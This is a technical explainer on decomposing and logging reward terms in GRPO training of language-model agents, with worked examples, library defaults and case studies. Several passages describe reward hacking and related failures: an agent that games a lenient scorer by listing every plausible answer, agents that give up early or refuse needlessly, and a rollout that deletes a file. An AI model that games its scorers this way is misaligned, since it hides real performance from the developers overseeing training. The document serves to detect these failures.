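A term's average score doesn't show how hard the term is pushing on the model. The model learns from the advantage, and GRPO's advantage splits exactly into one part per term. A rollout's distance from the group's mean total is the weighted sum of its distances from the mean of each term:

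$$R_i - \bar{R} = \sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar{r}_k)$$

Dividing both sides by $s$, the standard deviation of the group's totals, gives

$$A_i = \sum_k c_{k,i}, \qquad c_{k,i} = \frac{w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar{r}_k)}{s}$$

where $c_{k,i}$ is the contribution of term $k$ to the advantage of rollout $i$. In the four-rollout example, $s$ is 0.407 and the contributions are as follows (rounding puts some rows out by 0.01):

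| Rollout | Accuracy | Format | Efficiency | Safety | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 1.12 |
| B | 0.61 | −0.37 | −0.22 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| C | −1.84 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.31 | −1.27 |
| D | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.92 | −0.18 |

D's other three reward terms add up to +0.74, so its advantage is negative only because of the safety term. That term also adds 0.31 to each of the other three rollouts because they didn't delete anything.

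Each term's contributions add up to zero, so their average is always zero and isn't worth recording. Their standard deviation is more useful. It equals the term's realised influence divided by $s$, and is 1.23 for accuracy, 0.61 for safety, 0.25 for format and 0.16 for efficiency.

That figure has no sign, so it can't show whether the group pushes the model towards a term or away from it. The covariance between a term's contributions and the advantage shows the direction. The advantages in a group have a variance of 1, so these covariances add up to 1 and work as shares: 1.04 for accuracy, 0.08 for safety, −0.05 for format and −0.06 for efficiency. The two negative shares match the negative correlations found earlier for this group. Safety's share is small because D's right answer offset most of D's safety penalty, even though that penalty decided the sign of D's advantage. A developer who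 cares about safety should therefore record the standard deviation as well as the share.

Verma advises developers to check how much each term actually contributes, not just its weight. Amazon recommends a panel that automatically flags any term whose contribution barely varies. Contributions can also be separated by term in GDPO, where each one is the term's weight times its normalised score, divided by the standard deviation of the batch.

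If each score is recorded separately, a developer can also recompute the advantages of old rollouts under new weights. This shows how the new weights would initially change the policy, but not what policy training with them would eventually produce.

### Spread within a group and over the batch

There are two ways to measure how much a term varies, and they can give very different answers. For groups of equal size,

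$$\sigma^2_{\text{batch}} = \text{mean}(\sigma_g^2) + \text{var}(\mu_g)$$

where $\sigma_g$ and $\mu_g$ are a term's standard deviation and mean in group $g$. The first part is variation between rollouts for the same task, and the second is variation between tasks. GRPO subtracts each group's mean, so it learns only from the first part.

Here are two batches, each with two tasks and four rollouts per task, scored on a pass-or-fail term:

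| Scores on task 1 | Scores on task 2 | Mean | Standard deviation over the batch | Average standard deviation within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The term provides no training signal in the first batch and a strong one in the second, but its mean and batch-wide deviation are the same in both. The pass rate of a pass-or-fail term determines its batch-wide deviation, so logging the deviation gives no information beyond the mean.

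A reward term that has the same value for every rollout in a group has no effect on training for that group, whatever its weight. Alibaba Cloud's sample safety check would have no effect in any group, because it scores the prompt, which all the rollouts in a group share, instead of the agent's reply. Its scores would still differ from task to task, so its standard deviation across the batch could wrongly suggest that the term is working.

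Correlations between reward terms can also differ between a single task's rollouts and the whole batch. Suppose four rollouts on an easy task use 1, 1, 2 and 2 tool calls, and only the first is wrong. Four rollouts on a hard task use 6, 7, 8 and 9 calls, and only the last is right. The correlation between accuracy and efficiency is −0.58 within the easy group and −0.77 within the hard one, because extra calls helped on both tasks. Over all eight rollouts it is +0.32, because the easy task needed fewer calls and produced more right answers. A developer who looked only at the batch correlation would wrongly conclude that the two terms reinforce each other during GRPO training, which compares rollouts within each group.

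### What training libraries log by default

Hugging Face's TRL logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward function and of the weighted total, along with the share of rollouts in groups where every rollout has the same total. The total's standard deviation is normally averaged over groups, but it is computed across the whole batch if the developer chooses batch-wide scaling. The manual doesn't specify whether the standard deviations for the individual functions are group averages or batch-wide.

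Swift's *GRPO*, the manual page for another open-source training library, defines its logged statistics more clearly. Swift computes the mean and standard deviation of each reward function over all rollouts, but it computes the standard deviation of the total reward within each group and then averages across groups. The two kinds of standard deviation appear next to each other in the log but aren't comparable.

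Neither default log includes each term's spread within groups, its contribution to the advantage or its correlation with other terms. The share of groups with no spread in the total reward is a poor substitute, because the total can vary within a group even when only one term does.

verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for a library that trains diffusion models such as image generators, recommends also tracking the average spread within groups. That average typically starts to fall before the share of groups with no spread jumps. If the share stays above about half, the manual suspects saturation or tasks of the wrong difficulty. Both figures would be more informative if the trainer computed them for each term.

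Swift also has an option that saves each rollout's prompt and text, with its score from every reward function. Developers can later group the saved rows by step and prompt to compute everything above.

### What to save for each rollout

Verma's log has one line per rollout. Each line contains the agent's text, its tool calls, a digest of the tool outputs, the score on each reward term, and flags for truncated or unparseable output. The log also includes the versions of the reward code and the transcript parser.

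Suppose the format score jumps from 0.70 to 0.90 at step 400. If someone loosened the parser that day, the agent may not have changed. A developer who has recorded the parser version and the rollout text can check by scoring the same rollouts with both versions of the parser. Where a judge model supplies a score, the developer should record its version and instructions for the same reason.

Verma's reward function received only the transcript and the correct answer, so a parser had to extract the searches and their results from the text. One parsing error could therefore distort the grounding, cost and redundancy terms together.

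The record should also keep Alibaba Cloud's distinction between a wrong answer and a scoring error. Amazon's sample code returns 0.0 when a test process times out or fails to start, the same score it gives a program that fails every test. A separate status field, or a count of the tests that ran, would distinguish the two cases.

Full transcripts take a lot of space, so Verma suggests saving every transcript from evaluations but only a sample from training. The sample should consist of whole groups, because single rollouts from many groups can't show the spread within a group.

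### Amazon's dead correctness term

Amazon's 2026 coding agent, the one it taught to ask questions before writing code, shows how a fault in the most heavily weighted term can go unnoticed. (HKU SPACE, a college in Hong Kong, has reposted Amazon's account on its AI Hub.) The final version of the reward had four terms:

| Term | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | Share of hidden tests that the final code passes |
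| Asking before coding | 0.6 | 1 for asking in the first turn, 0.6 for asking later, 0 otherwise; the agent must also submit code |
| Guessing | 0.4 | −1 if the first turn is code |
| Repetition | 0.2 | −0.5 if the last two turns are more than 80% similar |

The share of rollouts with a clarifying question rose from 34% to 96%, but the correctness scorer returned the same value for every rollout, so its realised influence was 1.0 × 0 and it provided no training signal. Amazon says such faults usually arise because the test program never runs the model's code. For example, the tests may call a function by a different name, or an import may fail before any test runs.

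The total reward did not reveal that the correctness term was stuck. Ignoring repetition, the average total rose from −0.06 to 0.56, assuming that the stuck value was 0, that every rollout with a question asked it in the first turn and later submitted code, and that all the others guessed immediately. That rise looks like a successful run, but none of it came from correctness. Amazon adds that the loss, advantages and response length can also look healthy in such a case, because the other terms still vary.

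The fraction of groups in which every rollout gets the same total reward would also have been a late warning. With eight independent rollouts per group, all eight make the same choice about asking in under 4% of groups if 34% of rollouts ask, but in about 72% of groups if 96% ask. The fraction would have risen sharply only once the agent had learned to ask, and a developer could easily have mistaken the rise for ordinary saturation.

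A correctness mean stuck at 0.000 is easier to notice, but Amazon points out that a developer might attribute it to hard tasks. Amazon recommends tracking each term's standard deviation within groups and calls a flat value there "unambiguous". A flat value does show that the term isn't teaching the model anything, but it doesn't identify the cause, because a faulty scorer and tasks that the agent never solves both produce zero spread. Running the scorer on a program known to be correct distinguishes the two causes in minutes. Verma recommends testing a reward on good, bad and nearly right answers before training begins.

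In this case the batch-wide deviation would also have been zero, so anyone who looked at the correctness term by itself in the default logs of TRL or Swift would have seen the fault. The within-group deviation is essential when a scorer fails on only some tasks or gives each task its own constant score, because the mean and the batch-wide deviation then both look normal.

Another of Amazon's lessons, that one reward term can keep another from influencing training, doesn't follow from this run. Amazon says the sparse correctness term could no longer change the model's behavior once the asking term saturated. But a saturated term hardly varies, so under GRPO the other terms gain influence. The broken scorer is enough to explain the correctness term's lack of effect, though Amazon reports no results with a repaired scorer.

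### From pattern to likely cause

Once each term is plotted separately, certain patterns across the curves point to particular faults. This table draws mostly on failures that Verma and Amazon describe. Most patterns have more than one possible cause, so the last column gives a way to narrow down the cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Format up, accuracy flat | The agent has learned the layout first, or the scorer can't read its answers | Score some answers by hand |
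| Total up, held-out accuracy down | Easier terms have displaced accuracy, or the agent is exploiting a scorer | Compare contributions, then read rollouts with high scores |
| One term constant from the first step | Broken scorer, or tasks that are too hard | Run the scorer on a known right answer |
| Term varies over the batch but not within groups | The score depends only on the task, or every task is trivial or impossible | Score a good and a bad rollout for the same task |
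| Total flat, terms moving in opposite directions | The agent is trading one term for another | Check whether the weights allow that trade |
| Efficiency up, turns near the minimum, accuracy down | The agent gives up early | Look at efficiency among failed rollouts |
| Safety up, completed tasks down | Needless refusals | Test on harmless tasks |
| Format errors absent in training but common in tests | Training and testing build the prompt differently | Compare the exact prompts |
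| One term jumps between two steps | Someone changed the scoring code or the judge | Rescore saved rollouts |

If responses grow longer while accuracy stays flat, the cause may be outside the reward, in how the trainer averages the loss over tokens. Changing the reward weights won't fix that. Sources disagree about which averaging method causes the problem. Verma blames averaging over all the tokens in a batch and recommends averaging within each response first. Hugging Face says that averaging within each response, as the original GRPO formula does, also causes length bias because it penalises long responses too little. It says that averaging over all tokens reduces the bias and dividing by a constant removes it.

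### Turn counts as an early warning

An agent's behaviour can change before its scores do. In the four search-agent runs that normalised each term separately, Verma saw the number of turns per rollout spike about 15 steps before the reward fell, as the agent's number of searches became erratic. Verma suggests setting an alarm at roughly 1.5 times the usual number of turns. When it goes off, the developer should save a copy of the model and intervene at once, for instance by lowering the learning rate.

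This measurement is easy to record and probably worth having, but the evidence for the 15 steps is limited. It comes from one kind of agent, and all four runs failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often turn counts spike in successful runs. Verma writes in the summary that two of the four learned nothing, so it is unclear how far their reward could have fallen. Verma calibrated the threshold on the same runs and calls it a rule of thumb.

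More turns can also indicate progress. Verma's best agent began to answer some MuSiQue questions, which need several searches, as it learned to send about 2.5 queries per question. A sudden drop in turns is also worth investigating, because the agent may have learned to guess immediately, as it did in Amazon's first version.

### OpenAI's goblins

Separate scores also help trace odd behaviour to its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and by GPT-5.4 the habit was easy to notice. It was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

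OpenAI then examined outputs from reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others from the same task that didn't. In symbols, the comparison for a term $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = \text{mean}(r_k \mid \text{word present}) - \text{mean}(r_k \mid \text{word absent})$$

The reward for the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. A comparison like this requires storing each term's score with the text it scored. If OpenAI had recorded only the total, it might have learned that mentioning goblins raised the reward, but not which term raised it.

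The 76.2% shows only the direction of the preference, not its size, and creature words may have appeared alongside other playful touches that raised the score. OpenAI removed the reward anyway and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5, which had already started training, had the same habit.

Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to check for the word. No failing evaluation or sudden jump in a training metric had drawn attention to the habit, and a rising Nerdy score would have looked like success. Mentions of goblins also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt, although the Nerdy reward never applied to them. A developer who studied only those responses would have found no reward term that explained the increase.

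### Value decomposition

With GRPO, each term's contribution is a single number for the whole rollout. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues got a more detailed record by training agents to predict each term separately, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). Their agents controlled simulated machines, such as a spacecraft landing on a pad, and did not use language models.

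These agents learn a Q-function, a prediction of the reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. If the reward is a weighted sum, so is the prediction:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\,Q_k(s,a)$$

MacGlashan and colleagues measure a term's influence by how far the agent's next adjustment to its action would change if the term disappeared:

$$I_k = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q - \nabla_a Q_{\neg k} \big\rVert = \lambda\,|w_k|\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q_k \big\rVert$$

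Here $Q_{\neg k}$ is the prediction without term $k$, and $\lambda$ is a step size. The second form follows because the two predictions differ only by $w_k Q_k$. Influence is therefore the weight times the slope of the term's prediction. A term has little influence if its predicted reward is large but the same for every action, just as a term has no influence under GRPO if its values are all equal within a group.

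The separate predictions helped explain two faults. In the landing task, the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown. The simulator gave that reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's inputs didn't change in between. Adding an input for how long the craft had been still made the predictions much better.

In the second case, a two-legged robot had to cross obstacles but tended to stand still early in training. The penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, so the robot hardly explored. When MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight near zero and raised it to 1 during training, the robot made more progress early on and learned faster.

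The method can also show when a term matters within a single attempt. On one walk, the reward for moving forward outweighed the penalty for falling except at two moments, one of them at the edge of a pit. An equivalent for a language-model agent would show which tool call triggered the safety term.

The influence measure needs a Q-function, so a developer can't add it directly to GRPO, which doesn't have one. PPO's second network could predict each reward term separately, but it wouldn't provide the Q-function. Learning several predictions is also harder than learning one. The simplest version of the method performed worse than ordinary training until MacGlashan and colleagues made two corrections. They also warn that the predictions are only the agent's estimates and can be wrong.

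### What a gamed scorer looks like in the log

Verma recommends logging each reward term so that developers can see which one an agent is exploiting when the total reward rises and accuracy falls. This works when the agent raises one logged term by lowering another. For example, separate curves would show grounding rising as accuracy falls during training.

It is less certain that logging each term would have revealed the collapse of Verma's own agent under a linear reward. Verma says that the problem was visible only in held-out accuracy, and the published timeline gives the total training reward and the grounding score but no curve for $F_1$, the accuracy term. If $F_1$ fell during training, logging it would have revealed the trade-off without a held-out test. If it rose, the fault was a different one, because the agent was getting better on the training questions and worse on new ones.

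A flaw in the accuracy scorer is much harder to see. Suppose two agents are trained with Alibaba Cloud's sample scorer, which accepts a list of every plausible answer. One learns to answer questions, the other learns to write such lists, and both improve from 0.4 to 0.9. Their scores can be identical, in which case no statistic computed from them, including the means, the spreads within groups and the contributions, can distinguish the agents. A rise in message length might reveal the second agent's lists, but only if the developer records length.

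Harm doesn't appear in the log unless a reward term measures it. In the four-rollout example, rollout D deleted a file, but without a safety term its total would be 1.41, compared with 1.44 for rollout A. It would look like a good rollout that made one tool call too many.

### Held-out tests

A held-out measure is a test of the agent that isn't part of the reward. It needs a different scorer from the one used in training, such as an exact-match check or a person who reads a sample of answers. With the old scorer, the agent that lists every answer would score well even on new tasks.

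walkinglabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary*, from an online course, keeps accuracy on held-out tasks separate from the reward on those tasks. It advises developers to look at accuracy first and then use the reward and the turn counts to explain any change. Amazon's cloud division offers something similar as a service. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026), its evaluation jobs report the reward, pass@k (the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds) and measures of the agent's behaviour. A reward reported on new tasks will catch an agent that has memorised its training tasks, but it has the same blind spots as the training reward.

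The test also has to be large enough. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Verma calculates that near 50% accuracy the margin of error is 16.3 percentage points for 36 questions, 4.4 for 500 and 3.1 for 1,000. Verma uses 500 questions to choose between versions of a model and says that this is enough to detect a gap of 5 points. That is slightly optimistic, because both versions have a margin of error. If they answered separate sets of 500 questions, the margin on the difference would be 6.2 points. Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces that margin.

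A held-out test covers only what its designers thought to test. OpenAI's evaluations didn't detect the goblins, and a test that scores only answers wouldn't detect that an agent deleted a file while working out the correct answer.

### Reading transcripts

Reading the agent's transcripts can reveal problems that no reward term measures. Amazon recommends sorting them by the suspect term instead of by the total reward. In its run, the rollouts with the highest totals would have been those that asked first, and they might have satisfied a reader. If sorted by correctness, all the rollouts would have tied, including any whose code was plainly right.

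Low scores are also worth examining. In a sample line from Verma's log, the agent searched for the capital of Burkina Faso and gave an answer that began "Ouagadougou is the capital". Exact match scored it 0 and $F_1$ scored it 0.31, because the reference answer was little more than the name. By sorting failures in this way, Verma found that the agent often had the right evidence for questions from Natural Questions but worded its final answers imprecisely. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, it usually failed to find the evidence. Changing the reward's weights would fix neither problem, because the first calls for a better way of extracting the answer and the second for a better search tool.

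Reading randomly chosen transcripts finds common behaviours but often misses rare ones. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $q$ of rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ transcripts is $1-(1-q)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of rollouts, a developer has to read 299 transcripts, or nearly 3,000 if it occurs in 0.1%. Saving tool calls reduces the reading needed, because a program can search every rollout for specific actions, such as deleting files. People still need to read some transcripts at random, because a search finds only behaviour that someone has thought to look for.
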